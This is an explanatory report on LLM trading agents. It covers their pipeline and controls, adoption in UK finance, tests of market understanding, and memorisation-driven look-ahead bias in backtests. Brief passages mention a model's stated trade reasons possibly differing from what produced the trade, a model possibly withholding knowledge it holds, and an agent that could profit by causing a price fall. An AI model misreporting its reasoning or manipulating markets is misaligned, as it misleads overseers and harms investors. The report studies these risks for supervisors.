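# Language models in trading: the risks, and how regulators could test whether AI systems understand markets

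## How language models reach trading decisions

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on huge quantities of text to predict which words come next, which enables it to summarise documents, answer questions and follow written instructions. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Much of the information that moves financial markets is text, such as company announcements, central bank statements, news reports and analysts' notes. Banks and hedge funds use LLMs to analyse this text, and a few systems also trade on it. An LLM trading agent is a program that gives market data and news to an LLM and turns its replies into orders to buy or sell.

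Researchers have built many of these agents. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) covers 185 studies up to the end of September 2026. In 80 of them, a system produced tradable actions and its developers tested those actions in a live market, a simulation or a backtest (a replay of past markets that shows what a strategy would have earned). The paper divides the typical agent into perception (the information it takes in), memory, reasoning and execution. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) uses a similar division but puts control in the same layer as execution. This is a sensible addition because the checks between a model's reply and the market limit how much harm a bad reply can do.

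### From a headline to an order

In a hypothetical example, a fund owns 12,000 shares in a drug maker, last priced at $40 each, and the company announces before the market opens that its main clinical trial has failed.

A news feed delivers the announcement, and the agent's software gathers the latest price, recent trading volume, the size of the fund's holding and the fund's cash. Many agents also look up their earlier decisions and the results. These records are the memory in Xia and colleagues' scheme.

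The software then writes all this into a prompt, the text that the model receives. The prompt also includes standing instructions, written long before, that set the fund's goal, the shares it may trade, the most it may hold in one company and the format of the reply. The model can fill gaps in the prompt only from its training data, which contain little or nothing from after a date called the training cutoff. If the drug maker sold its second-best product to a rival after that date and the prompt doesn't mention the sale, the model may well reply as if the company still owned the product.

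The model then generates a reply to sell all 12,000 shares at no less than $31 each, giving the reason that the failed drug accounted for most of the sales that investors expected. The reply is only text, so nothing has happened in the market yet. Ordinary software has to extract the company, whether to buy or sell, the quantity and the price limit, and discard the reply if any of these is missing or makes no sense.

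The firm's pre-trade controls then check the order. *AI in Trading* (2026) describes the usual ones. It is a practitioners' review from the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body whose members trade in wholesale markets. Price collars block orders too far from the current price, and other controls cap order size and limit positions and losses. These controls sit outside the AI, so they apply whatever the model produces. If the order passes, a broker sends it to an exchange and reports how many shares it sold and at what price. The agent records this, and the next prompt starts from that result.

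People can intervene at several points in this process. Before trading starts, they write the instructions and set the limits. They can require a trader's approval before the model's reply becomes an order. While the agent runs, they can monitor it and use a kill switch, a control that stops an algorithm, a firm or a market from trading. They can also review the logs afterwards, but this only helps prevent later mistakes. Requiring approval for every trade gives people the most control, but it loses most of the speed that made automation attractive. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, thought it unlikely that firms could realistically keep a human in the loop for all agent actions.

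### What the order meets in the market

An exchange keeps an order book, a running list of the prices and quantities at which traders are willing to buy and sell. Suppose the book has buyers for 3,000 shares at $33, 4,000 at $32 and 5,000 at $31 when the fund's order arrives, and the order uses up all of them. The fund receives an average of $31.83 a share, although the screen showed $33 when the order left, and the next seller will find only buyers below $31. Traders use the term "price impact" for the change in price that an order itself causes.

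The size of the impact depends on liquidity, meaning how much traders can buy or sell quickly without moving the price far. Much of it comes from market makers, firms that quote prices to both buyers and sellers and earn the difference between the two prices. When bad news breaks, they may quote lower prices or smaller amounts, so liquidity can shrink just as many holders want to sell.

Leverage, the use of borrowed money to hold a larger position, can force an investor to sell. A fund with $10 million of its own and $40 million of loans owns $50 million of assets. A 10% fall costs it $5 million, half of its own money, and its lenders may then demand repayment or more collateral. If they do, the fund has to sell, whether or not it thinks the price is fair. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, cites market intelligence that suggested hedge funds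 cutting their leverage had helped to push up French government bond yields.

Backtests are limited because past prices do not react to simulated orders, so the developer has to assume some price impact or ignore it. An LLM whose training cutoff falls after the test period may also have learned from its training data what happened in the market.

### Four uses

The hypothetical fund let its agent handle every step of a trading decision. Most firms delegate only some of the steps, and which ones they delegate makes a large difference.

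In their most modest use, language models summarise research, review trade documents or turn a client's chat message into a draft trade ticket, and a person reads the result. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a commentary from the McCombs School of Business, describes how two hedge-fund firms use them. Man Group's AlphaGPT system drafts rationales for trades and flags oddities in unusual data sets before they reach live signals. At D.E. Shaw, individual desks build their own tools, while a central team enforces prompt logging and the rules on which models staff may use.

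A model can also score text to produce a signal. The drug maker's announcement becomes a number, say −0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1, which goes into a conventional forecasting model with many other inputs. FMSB gives the example of a currency dealer that streams buying and selling prices to clients. LLMs convert news, central bank material and analysts' reports into signals about sentiment and the economy. A second layer of models uses those signals to predict prices or client interest, compares the dealer's positions with its appetite for risk, and estimates the cost of trading. Pricing and execution algorithms then determine how, where and when to trade, and automated limits come last. The dealer keeps the LLM several steps away from clients and exchanges because the LLM responds too slowly. An advantage of this distance is that analysts can test a score against later outcomes with statistical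 methods they have used for decades.

A model goes further when it recommends specific trades and a person decides whether to make them. The fictional hedge fund in Institutional Investor's *Agents on the Org Chart* works this way. One agent generates research and drafts trade ideas, another monitors the portfolio against its risk limits, another reconciles positions, and each reports to a human. The value of this oversight depends on how carefully the human reviews the agents' work. In a case about client pricing, FMSB warns that traders may come to rely on AI-generated summaries without applying their own judgement, as they sometimes do with other aids.

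When an agent trades alone, its reply becomes an order without anyone's approval, subject to whatever limits the software enforces. The 80 systems in Xia and colleagues' core group trade this way, at least in tests.

Scoring is hard to place in a ranking of these uses by autonomy. A recommendation takes effect only if a person acts on it, but a score can pass through three layers of software and change a price without anyone reading the text or the number. A firm can therefore truthfully report that no LLM trades on its behalf while an LLM's mistakes still affect its quotes.

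### How older trading algorithms differ

Firms used automated trading long before language models, and FMSB notes that many now rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions. In the simplest kind, a programmer writes a rule such as "if the price falls 2% below its twenty-day average, buy 500 shares." The same input always gives the same output, and anyone who can read the code can see why the program placed an order. Because this rule uses only prices, the program can't respond to news such as a failed drug trial until the price moves.

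In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error instead of following written rules. It acts, receives a numerical reward (often profit after costs) and adjusts itself to earn more. In another of FMSB's illustrative cases, two dealers separately deploy reinforcement-learning agents to make markets in corporate bonds, and each agent keeps changing its prices and order sizes based on its own results. Such an agent has practised the task it performs, but only that task, and only on the kinds of data its developers chose.

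An LLM is first trained to predict text, and its ability to respond to a falling share price comes from that training, any later tuning and the prompt. Because its training is so broad, it can respond to events that no programmer foresaw, and a developer can change its strategy by rewriting a paragraph of instructions. This breadth also makes it harder to check. Many LLM systems choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce different replies, whereas FMSB wants validators to establish, at a minimum, that a model's outputs are reproducible under equivalent conditions. Unlike an older algorithm, an LLM also supplies a fluent reason for each trade, but that reason may not be what produced the trade. Xia and colleagues call for structured decision logs partly to check this.

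Gong divides this history into algorithmic, machine-learning and agentic finance, based mainly on how much firms automate and secondarily on how sophisticated the model is. On that view, using an LLM only to score headlines is a new way to do an existing task. Finance becomes agentic when one system gathers the information, interprets it, chooses the action and carries it out. Real trading systems mix all of these methods. FMSB's currency dealer, for example, has an LLM at one end, reinforcement learning in the middle and fixed limits at the other end.

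### How far adoption has gone

The best recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, and published on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that 196 firms replied and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, which asked about AI agents in detail. Of those 105, 80% used agents to support human decisions and 46% had agents that could carry out actions within predefined rules. Conditional autonomy, where a human must approve certain actions, was reported by 22%, and broad autonomy with little human involvement in real time by 2%, or about two firms. The groups overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent.

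These numbers cover financial services as a whole, including insurers and retail banks, and the most common agents did office work or wrote code. A much smaller share, at most 9% of the full respondents, used agents for sensitive activities such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers, or planned to within a year. The share already using agents to execute trades could therefore be lower than 9%. The share of firms using AI of any kind rose from 75% in 2024 to 86%, though the regulators cautioned against comparing the two figures closely because the respondents and the scope had changed.

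Nearly half of the firms in a survey reported by Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, had generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or code) in production. But JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a summary of Financial Times coverage by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

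The FMSB review, from February 2026, gives the fullest picture of AI on trading desks. Its contributors most often saw AI used as a small module in a larger system, for example to forecast prices, measure liquidity or recommend a trading venue. As far as they knew, generative AI was not used for direct trading, and they reported that humans supervise every market-facing system. This is the industry's own account, from a working group whose chair runs electronic trading and quantitative teams at Bank of America, according to The Full FX's *AI in Markets*. Firms that would rather avoid new rules have some interest in finding their existing controls adequate. The review is also based on discussions with members and gives no count of systems.

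In her June speech, Breeden also said that trading firms used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. She was citing the FMSB review, so her speech does not independently confirm it. The October survey is separate evidence, and it supports the review on the main point. Breeden added that the position could change quickly, and by November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was warning that more autonomous systems could amplify volatility, as Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported.

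Traders expect a slower change. In *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), they pointed to the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They have an interest in protecting their jobs, but their point about relationships has some force in markets where large deals still depend on phone calls. Gong also thinks "bounded autonomy" is the most likely near-term outcome, with agents working as supervised assistants, monitors and tightly constrained execution tools.

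Private investors may hand trading decisions to language models before banks do. At least ten brokers and platform vendors connected AI agents to live client accounts in the first half of 2026, according to an analysis cited in Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived*, and no regulator had written rules aimed at the practice. The count does not show how many customers switched the agents on or how much the agents traded. People seem hesitant so far. Ingham (2026), in *Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial tasks*, reported a poll by the research firm Attest in which three-quarters of UK adults would give AI some financial tasks, but few would let it move their savings or trade their investments. Someone who does hand over an account has to write the instructions, choose the limits and notice when the agent has gone wrong, which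 is work that a bank divides among several people.

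## What it means to understand a market

An agent that is about to fail can be hard to spot because its past results may look excellent. It may have traded for years on a pattern that happened to hold, and its owner learns this only when the pattern breaks. Catching the problem earlier requires checking whether the agent bases its decisions on how the market works or only on what usually happened before.

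For testing purposes, a system understands a market to the extent that its decisions depend on the causes of price changes, and so remain sensible when conditions differ from those in its past data. Some of these causes are part of market structure, meaning who trades, under what rules, with how much borrowed money, and who may be forced to sell. Others are part of market dynamics, meaning how prices, liquidity and traders' behaviour change in response to events and to one another. Understanding comes in degrees, and a system may have it for some questions but not others. The definition leaves out consciousness because a supervisor (a public body that oversees financial firms or markets) could not test for it.

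### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. The first level, association, is about what tends to go with what, such as what government bonds usually do when shares fall. Past prices are enough to answer that question. The second level, intervention, is about the result of an action, such as what would happen to bond prices if the central bank raised its interest rate by one percentage point tomorrow. The third level, counterfactuals, is about what would have happened if one part of the past had been different. For example, bonds fell in 2022, and a counterfactual question is whether they would still have fallen if the central bank had left rates alone.

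P(y | x) is the probability of y for someone who observes x, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when someone sets x. Observing x can make y more likely even when setting x makes y less likely. Central banks tend to cut rates in recessions, when shares are often falling, so a system that learns only from past data may associate rate cuts with falling shares. Yet a cut by itself usually helps share prices, because it makes borrowing cheaper and supports spending.

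Data from a lower level of the causal hierarchy are almost never enough to answer a question at a higher one, according to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) adds that each higher level requires stronger assumptions or more data. In medicine, researchers can often get the extra data from a randomised trial. Central banks won't set interest rates at random for an experiment, so a causal account of a market must rely heavily on assumptions about why people buy and sell.

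The philosopher Tim Maudlin disputes the distinction between the upper two levels, intervention and counterfactuals. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) reports his objection that the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning. This matters little for the working definition, which only needs to distinguish association from the two levels above it.

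### Four marks of understanding

Understanding should have visible effects on a system's decisions, even though nobody can observe it directly. The hypothetical drug maker with the failed trial can illustrate these effects.

An agent should make the same decision when only irrelevant details change. Suppose a tester replaces the company's name in an announcement with an invented one and reorders the paragraphs, but keeps every relevant fact. If the agent sells after reading the original and holds after reading the altered version, it was responding to the name or the paragraph order. A real name can carry relevant information, such as a history of misleading investors, and the tester must include that information in the altered version.

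An AI system's decisions should also respond correctly to relevant changes. If the failed drug accounted for 5% of expected sales instead of most of them, selling the whole holding would make much less sense. A counterfactual test changes one fact like this and checks whether the decision changes as it should. A program that always replies "hold" would pass every test that changes only names, so a tester needs to change relevant facts too.

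The system should be able to state when it expects a pattern it relies on to fail. For example, a failed drug trial normally lowers a company's share price, but the price may barely move if investors already expected the failure. The system has to state such exceptions in advance and then act consistently with them, because a language model can produce a plausible exception for almost anything.

Finally, its confidence should match its accuracy. Of 100 forecasts that it gives with 80% confidence, about 80 should come true. A system can meet this standard without understanding the market. If shares rise on 53% of days, a program that forecasts a 53% chance of a rise every day will have confidence that matches its long-run accuracy. The match is evidence of understanding only if it persists when conditions change, which means that the system should become less confident in unfamiliar conditions.

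### When shares and government bonds fall together

Governments borrow by selling bonds, most of which pay fixed amounts on fixed dates. When interest rates rise, new bonds pay more and older ones lose value. At the start of 2022 a new ten-year US government bond paid about $15 a year for each $1,000 invested. By the end of the year new ones paid about $39, which made the older bond worth roughly $824. Even with the year's interest, its owner had lost 16%.

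For two decades before 2022, bonds mostly protected investors when shares fell. Campbell, Pflueger and Viceira (2026), in *Bond-Stock Comovements*, estimated the beta of bonds to shares, which is how far, and in which direction, bond returns tend to move when shares move by 1%. Using daily data from the US, the UK and Europe, they found that the beta was generally positive in the late twentieth century and turned negative around 2000. In the 2008 crisis, government bonds rallied while shares collapsed. A system trained on data from 2000 to 2021 could easily have learned that bonds rise when shares fall.

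That rule depended on the usual reason for falling shares. When spending weakens, profits and inflation tend to fall, the central bank cuts rates, and existing bonds gain value. An inflation shock, such as a jump in the oil price, works differently. The bond's fixed payments will buy less, so investors pay less for them. If the central bank then raises rates hard, bonds fall further. The higher rates also slow the economy and reduce what future profits are worth today, so shares fall too. Campbell and colleagues draw on a model by Pflueger in which the outcome depends on the central bank's response as well as on the shock:

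| What happens | Central bank's response | Shares | Long-term government bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending weakens | Cuts rates | Fall | Rise |
| A supply shock raises inflation | Raises rates hard | Fall | Fall |
| A supply shock raises inflation | Holds rates steady | Tend to rise | Fall |

In 2022 US inflation peaked at 9.1%, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its interest rate by more than four percentage points. US shares returned −18.1% and US government bonds −17.0%, according to Cambridge Associates' *Decades of Data*. The bond loss varies with the index used. Stanton (2022), in *The U.S. Treasury market just suffered its worst-ever annual loss in 2022*, reported −12.5% for the Bloomberg US Treasury Index, which was still the worst year in the index's four-decade history. Fortune (2023) reported −13% for the wider US bond market and called 2022 the first year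 on record in which shares and bonds each fell by double digits. With a 13% bond loss, a traditional portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds lost about 16%.

In January 2022, a system with a causal account could have replied that bonds would cushion a fall in shares caused by weak spending, but not one caused by inflation forcing the Federal Reserve to raise rates sharply. Inflation in many rich countries was already at its highest in four decades, so the system could have advised against counting on bonds for protection without predicting how far rates would rise. Stanton noted that market prices that month implied only four quarter-point increases over the year.

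However, Campbell and colleagues found that betas calculated from daily data and averaged over three years stayed negative through 2021 and 2022 and turned positive only later. They suggest that investors feared supply shocks but expected a mild response from the Federal Reserve until it had raised rates several times. Bonds can fall over a year and still tend to rise on the worst days for shares. A system that checked its rule against this average would have found that the rule still held while the portfolio was losing 16%.

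Shares and bonds fell together again in March 2026, when war with Iran pushed up the price of oil. Bloomberg's *Wall Street's Safety Net Is Giving Way as Iran War Hits Markets* (2026) described investors as torn between fear of inflation and fear of a slowdown, and US payrolls fell unexpectedly that Friday. A causal account would have given an investor reason to hold a smaller position and be less sure of it, even though it could not have predicted which fear would have more effect on prices.

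Models can now easily explain the 2022 market because they can train on years of commentary about it. In *Can LLMs Understand What They Predict?*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. They collected 937 news events from 2018 to 2025 and paired each with the previous 63 trading days of 20 market indicators. Six LLMs had to draw a causal graph for each event, giving the indicators it would move, the direction of each effect and a written reason. Nobody knows the true graph, so they gave each LLM's graph to a separate forecasting model and checked whether it improved forecasts for the next 7 or 15 days.

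The language models' graphs mostly didn't improve the forecasts. Graphs from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, increased the average error by 4.5%. Those from the larger Llama-3.3-70B reduced it by 3.7% but made the forecast returns look less like real ones overall, and no model's graphs improved both accuracy and realism. The forecaster could use a good graph, since graphs that the researchers built statistically, with the help of hindsight, cut its error by 13.6%. The test is indirect, because a sound causal account may add little to a forecast over a week or two, when much of what moves prices is fresh news. Several of the six models also date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

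Llama-3.1-8B reused identical wording in its written reasons for 58% of the direct effects it proposed. For one event, it wrote that the dollar would strengthen as investors looked for safety, then marked the effect on the dollar as negative. A supervisor who read only the explanation would have missed the contradiction.

### Why markets are harder to model than physical systems

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that statistical relations in an economy reflect people's decisions, which change when policy changes. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, implies that a relation estimated under one policy may fail under another. Measurements of how a steel beam bends don't have this problem, because the beam behaves the same way when the building code changes.

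The standard example is the Phillips curve, the old finding that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. It seemed that governments could get more jobs by accepting more inflation. But once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and much of the gain in jobs disappears.

The relation between shares and bonds is open to the same critique. Economists have attributed its switch around 2000 partly to luck, because supply shocks became less of a concern, and partly to policy, because the Federal Reserve moved towards a more gradual approach that gave more weight to output. Pflueger's model reproduces the positive betas of the 1980s only when it combines volatile supply shocks with an aggressive central bank. If that is right, prices from a single policy era can't show what would happen under another, however many days they cover.

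Traders can also change a market by acting on their beliefs about it. The investor George Soros calls this reflexivity. In *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle* (Soros, 2014), he contrasts the statement that it is raining, which is true or false whatever people think, with statements whose truth can depend on how people respond to them. Suppose a trusted forecaster announces on Monday that a share will rise 5% by Friday. Traders buy at once, the price rises 5% by lunchtime, and anyone who buys on Tuesday has missed the gain. A forecast of a fall can cause the fall, especially if lower prices force indebted holders to sell.

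Soros credits earlier writers with much of the idea, including Keynes, who compared financial markets to a beauty contest in which the participants guess who will be the most popular choice. He also concedes that nobody has rigorously analysed these feedback loops, so reflexivity is more useful as a warning than as a method. A forecast that works while one small fund uses it may stop working when a thousand LLM trading agents use it, and past prices don't reflect those agents' trading.

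A system that understands a market can keep track of which relationships depend on current policy or on other traders' beliefs, and rely on them less when those policies or beliefs change. Nobody should expect it to predict the market precisely.

### A lucky rule and an unlucky analyst

A simple trend-following rule buys whatever has risen over the past twelve months and sells whatever has fallen. It could have made money in 2022 by selling bonds as they kept falling. Because it uses only prices, it also passes any test that changes a company's name. But it treats a rise caused by higher profits the same as one caused by a false rumour, even after the company has denied the rumour. It doesn't specify when trends should end, and it attaches no confidence to its trades. By the definition above, the rule has almost no understanding, however much it earns. Its designers may understand a good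 deal, such as why investors react slowly to news, and they can switch the rule off when those reasons no longer apply.

An analyst can also understand a market and lose money. Suppose her reasoning gives her a 60% chance of being right on each of ten independent bets of equal size. She will lose more bets than she wins about 17% of the time. She may also be right about where prices are going but run out of money before they get there. She still meets the definition of understanding if she knew her chances were 60% and stated the conditions under which each bet would fail. Profit is weak evidence of understanding in both cases because it also depends on luck and timing.

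### Would reliable behaviour be enough?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that supervisors should care about understanding. The argument has four premises:

1. A supervisor's job is to prevent harm to clients and markets.
2. A trader can cause such harm only through actions, such as orders and quotes, so reliable behaviour is all that a supervisor needs.
3. Supervisors already treat people this way. They set limits, monitor trading and hold firms responsible, but they don't test whether a human trader understands markets.
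4. There is no good reason to ask more of software than of people.

If these claims hold, tests of understanding are a distraction. The claim about the supervisor's job is hard to dispute, and the one about human traders is roughly true. Some traders sit licensing exams, but these mostly cover rules and products.

An agent's past trading may not show whether it is reliable. Two agents that traded from 2000 to 2021 could have almost the same record even if one always bought bonds when shares fell and the other did so unless inflation had caused the fall, because inflation rarely caused falls in those years. A supervisor who had only the records could not tell which agent would fail in 2022. Past behaviour is evidence about past conditions, and the data may not include the conditions that do the most damage.

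The sceptic can reasonably answer that supervisors should simply test behaviour in more conditions, including invented ones, but performing well across those conditions also requires a form of understanding. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, measured an agent's performance by regret, the gap between the expected result of the best possible decisions and that of the agent's own. They proved that if regret stays small across a large enough set of changes to the environment, the agent's decisions contain an approximate causal model of that environment. The model becomes exact as regret falls to zero.

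The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's best decision changes. Suppose an agent must choose between bonds and cash before a shock, and cash earns nothing. Bonds will gain 8% if spending weakens and lose 12% if inflation jumps. Bonds become the better choice once the probability of weak spending passes 60%, because 0.6 × 8 equals 0.4 × 12. An observer who sees the agent switch at 60% can infer, without asking for an explanation, that it acts as if the possible loss is one and a half times the possible gain. With enough switching points, an observer can reconstruct the whole causal model.

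So an agent that is reliable across a wide range of changed conditions already has something close to understanding, but having been reliable so far isn't enough. The theorem requires robustness to changes in every relevant variable, which no trading record could establish. The original version also assumed that the agent's decisions don't affect its environment, but a trader's orders move prices. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extended the result to agents whose actions change their environment. But Richens and Everitt note that their framework does not naturally cover a change in the set of variables itself, which can happen in a market when a new product or kind of trader arrives. Nor does the theorem imply that an agent can put its causal model into words. Some experiments look for such a model inside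 the network.

A human trader who sees inflation soaring may hesitate or phone the risk desk, and thousands of traders are less likely than copies of one model to react identically. But human judgement is fallible too, since professional investors who relied on bonds for protection also lost money in 2022. Conventional risk models can also rest on outdated relationships. Steil (2026) argued in *Rising Stock-Bond Volatility Correlation Is Undermining Global Risk Models* that regulators should make banks change how they manage risk, because expected volatility in shares and in US government bonds now tends to rise together even outside crises.

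The objection is partly right. All four marks are patterns of behaviour, so a supervisor who looks for them is still testing behaviour, but under more varied conditions. For an agent with a narrow task and tight limits, such as splitting a large order into small ones under a price cap, ordinary testing may well be enough. Understanding also doesn't guarantee good conduct. An agent that can work out which funds will have to sell if prices fall another 5% could use that knowledge to avoid adding to the fall or to profit by causing it.

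## When a model remembers the past it is tested on

On 28 July 2020 Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. Suppose a developer replays that week for an LLM trading agent, which reads the announcement and buys. The backtest shows a large profit, but the model may have bought only because its training data included articles about the jump.

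In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) asked Llama-3.3-70B whether Kodak's share price went up or down on 29 July 2020. Llama-3.3-70B is an open model from Meta with a training cutoff of December 2023. They gave it no news, only the company's name, its stock market code and the date. The model put a probability of about 0.9999 on "up".

Look-ahead bias occurs when a strategy uses information that did not exist at the time of its decision. Older trading programs suffer from it when a developer feeds them the wrong data, such as company accounts that include corrections made months later. Checking the date of every input solves that problem, but it isn't enough for an LLM, because later information can also be stored in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A backtest on years before the training cutoff may therefore measure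 the model's recall instead of its trading skill.

### Prices, events and hindsight

The most direct way a model can use its memory in a test is to recall a past price. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a cutoff of October 2023, for economic and market figures from January 1990 onwards, giving it little more than the name of the series and the date. They also showed it the Wall Street Journal's front-page headlines from one day at a time, about nine per day, and asked when the headlines had appeared.

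| What GPT-4o had to supply | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 daily close (average error) | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Direction of the S&P 500's daily move | 80.6% right | 45.7% right |
| US unemployment rate (average error) | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Year of the headlines | 98.5% right | 28.8% right |
| Exact date of the headlines | 47.0% right | 7.9% right |

Whether a model gets the direction of a move right is a better test of memory than the size of its error. When the researchers also supplied the previous two closing values, the average error after the cutoff fell to 0.64% because the index rarely moves far in a day, but GPT-4o still got the direction right only 54% of the time. Its memory was better for large companies and recent years. In the decade before the cutoff, its average error for month-end share prices was 3% for the largest fifth of companies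 and 15% for the smallest fifth. A backtest on a few famous technology shares, a common choice, is therefore especially likely to be distorted by memory.

A model can also profit from remembering events without knowing any exact price. If it recognises the week a bank failed, it may know how the market reacted. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 on 2,000 questions about the period from January 2022 to June 2023. The models averaged 93% on questions about how shares reacted to events, such as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, and 85% on questions about particular prices.

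General hindsight is harder to detect because the model need not recall any particular fact. Thousands of later articles describe Nvidia as a winner from artificial intelligence, so a model choosing among chip makers in a 2016 backtest may favour it without remembering any dates. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a 2007 article about housing. "Optimistic" may have been a fair label at the time, but a model trained on accounts of the 2008 crisis may label it "negative". The problem therefore also affects firms that use an LLM only to score text, though extracting names or reported figures is usually safe. The researchers suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next.

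### How much of the profit comes from memory

A model can store an outcome without using it in a forecast. To find out whether Llama-3.3-70B used what it had stored, Gao and colleagues asked it about each company and date as they had about Kodak, and also allowed the answer "unknown". The model assigns a probability to each answer, so they could calculate a recall score:

recall score = P(up) + P(down)

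A recall score near 1 means that the model commits to a direction without any news. In a separate test, the model rated 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, neutral or bad for the company's share price. A rating one step better, such as good instead of neutral, went with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. This link was 0.067 percentage points stronger, or about a third, when the recall score was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) higher. If the model made no use of memory, the link should be about as strong for low recall scores as for high ones.

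The recall score fell almost to zero for dates in 2024, which is strong evidence that it measures memory. The extra accuracy at high scores also disappeared in 2024, but this is weaker evidence because the scores hardly varied that year. Headlines may also carry more information about the price on heavily reported days, which could produce some of the same pattern without any recall.

Li and colleagues measured the effect on trading returns by running five published agents, all using GPT-4o, on shares in the Nasdaq-100, a US index dominated by technology companies. They compared April to September 2021, well before the cutoff, with July to December 2024, after it. The market rose by nearly the same amount in both periods, 13.8% and 13.4%, but the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later one. Their Sharpe ratios, which divide the return above that of cash by its volatility,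 were 51% to 62% lower. The returns shrank by at least half but did not vanish, although the paper describes them as collapsing to a statistical zero.

Memory may not explain the whole decline. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* that market conditions also differ after the cutoff, and two periods with the same index return can still differ in which shares rose and how smoothly. In another experiment in *Profit Mirage*, Li and colleagues avoided this problem by testing two small models on the same period, the first half of 2022, before and after further training on data that included it. One model's accuracy on that period rose from 52% to 72% and the other's from 55% to 77%, while their accuracy on data they had never seen fell by about a fifth. A firm that saw only the improved scores could easily have concluded that its model had become better at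 forecasting.

Memory does not always help, however. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite Glasserman and Lin, who found that removing company names from headlines improved a model's forecasts, even within its training period. Information the model had learned about a company apparently interfered with its assessment of the news.

### Why an instruction to forget does not work

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to use only information from before a certain date, but this doesn't change the model's parameters. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for quarterly US growth rates and told it to ignore everything after 2010. When this instruction appeared only in the system prompt, the model correctly placed growth above or below 2.5% for 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of later ones. For the handful of quarters after the model's actual training cutoff, the figure was 40%.

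When the question repeated the instruction, GPT-4o declined to answer for 38 of the 51 quarters after 2010 and answered 69% of the rest correctly. This looks more like forgetting, but the model may only have withheld what it knew.

The researchers prove that a model's answers alone cannot show whether it is forecasting past events or remembering them. Let θ be the parameters of the finished model, and θₜ the parameters it would have had if its training data had ended at date t. The tester wants the forecast that θₜ would have produced, but that model doesn't exist, so the tester can only prompt θ. A correct forecast from θ may come from skill or recall, and a wrong one may be a real error or an imitation of what forecasters believed at the time. Training the model further to forget what happened after t leaves the same problem, unless someone can examine its parameters and confirm that the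 information is gone.

### Hiding names and dates

A blind run is a backtest in which the developer hides company names and dates from the model. It works only if the remaining details don't identify the company or the period. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from the opening statements of company earnings calls, then asked GPT-4o to identify the company and the quarter. It correctly named the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from one text about production delays and a large order. It identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, in 66% of calls by large companies and in 31% of calls by small ones. It was much worse at dates, naming the exact quarter for 93% of Apple's calls but only about 1% of Microsoft's.

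Models are less likely to identify a company from a short masked text. From a single masked headline, GPT-4o named the right company 7.5% of the time among the largest companies, hardly better than always guessing the one with the most headlines (7.0%). But masking a headline may also remove details that an analyst would need, so if the model forecasts badly, the tester cannot tell whether the cause is a lack of skill or the missing details.

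Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed text altogether in *From Knowing to Doing*. In their benchmark, KTD-FIN, published in May 2026, agents trade the shares in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in mainland China. Each agent starts with one million yuan and pays trading costs. It sees prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them, but no news or company accounts. Software between the agent and the data replaces real stock codes with aliases such as "asset_0006" and real dates with day numbers, including in the agent's search results. The aliases stay the same within a run and change between runs.

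The researchers compared four masking conditions. The last column describes the reasons that one model, Step-3.5-Flash, gave for its trades.

| Condition | Stock codes | Dates | Reasons for trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | Real | Real | Brands, industries, particular past trading days |
| Stock-blind | Hidden | Real | Vague remarks about valuation |
| Date-blind | Real | Hidden | Industries and reputations |
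| Blinded | Hidden | Hidden | Recent returns, volatility and rankings |

With real codes visible, the model called one company a "liquor leader", which it could not have learned from prices. In a version of the test that gave it codes but no market data, it traded when the codes were real and held cash when they were aliases. Yet when it could research the market, hiding the codes and dates changed its returns very little. Its median return over ten short periods was −2.1% with them visible and −1.8% with them hidden. Three other models, GPT-5.5, Doubao-Seed-2.0 and Claude Opus 4.7, did between 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points better with codes and dates visible.

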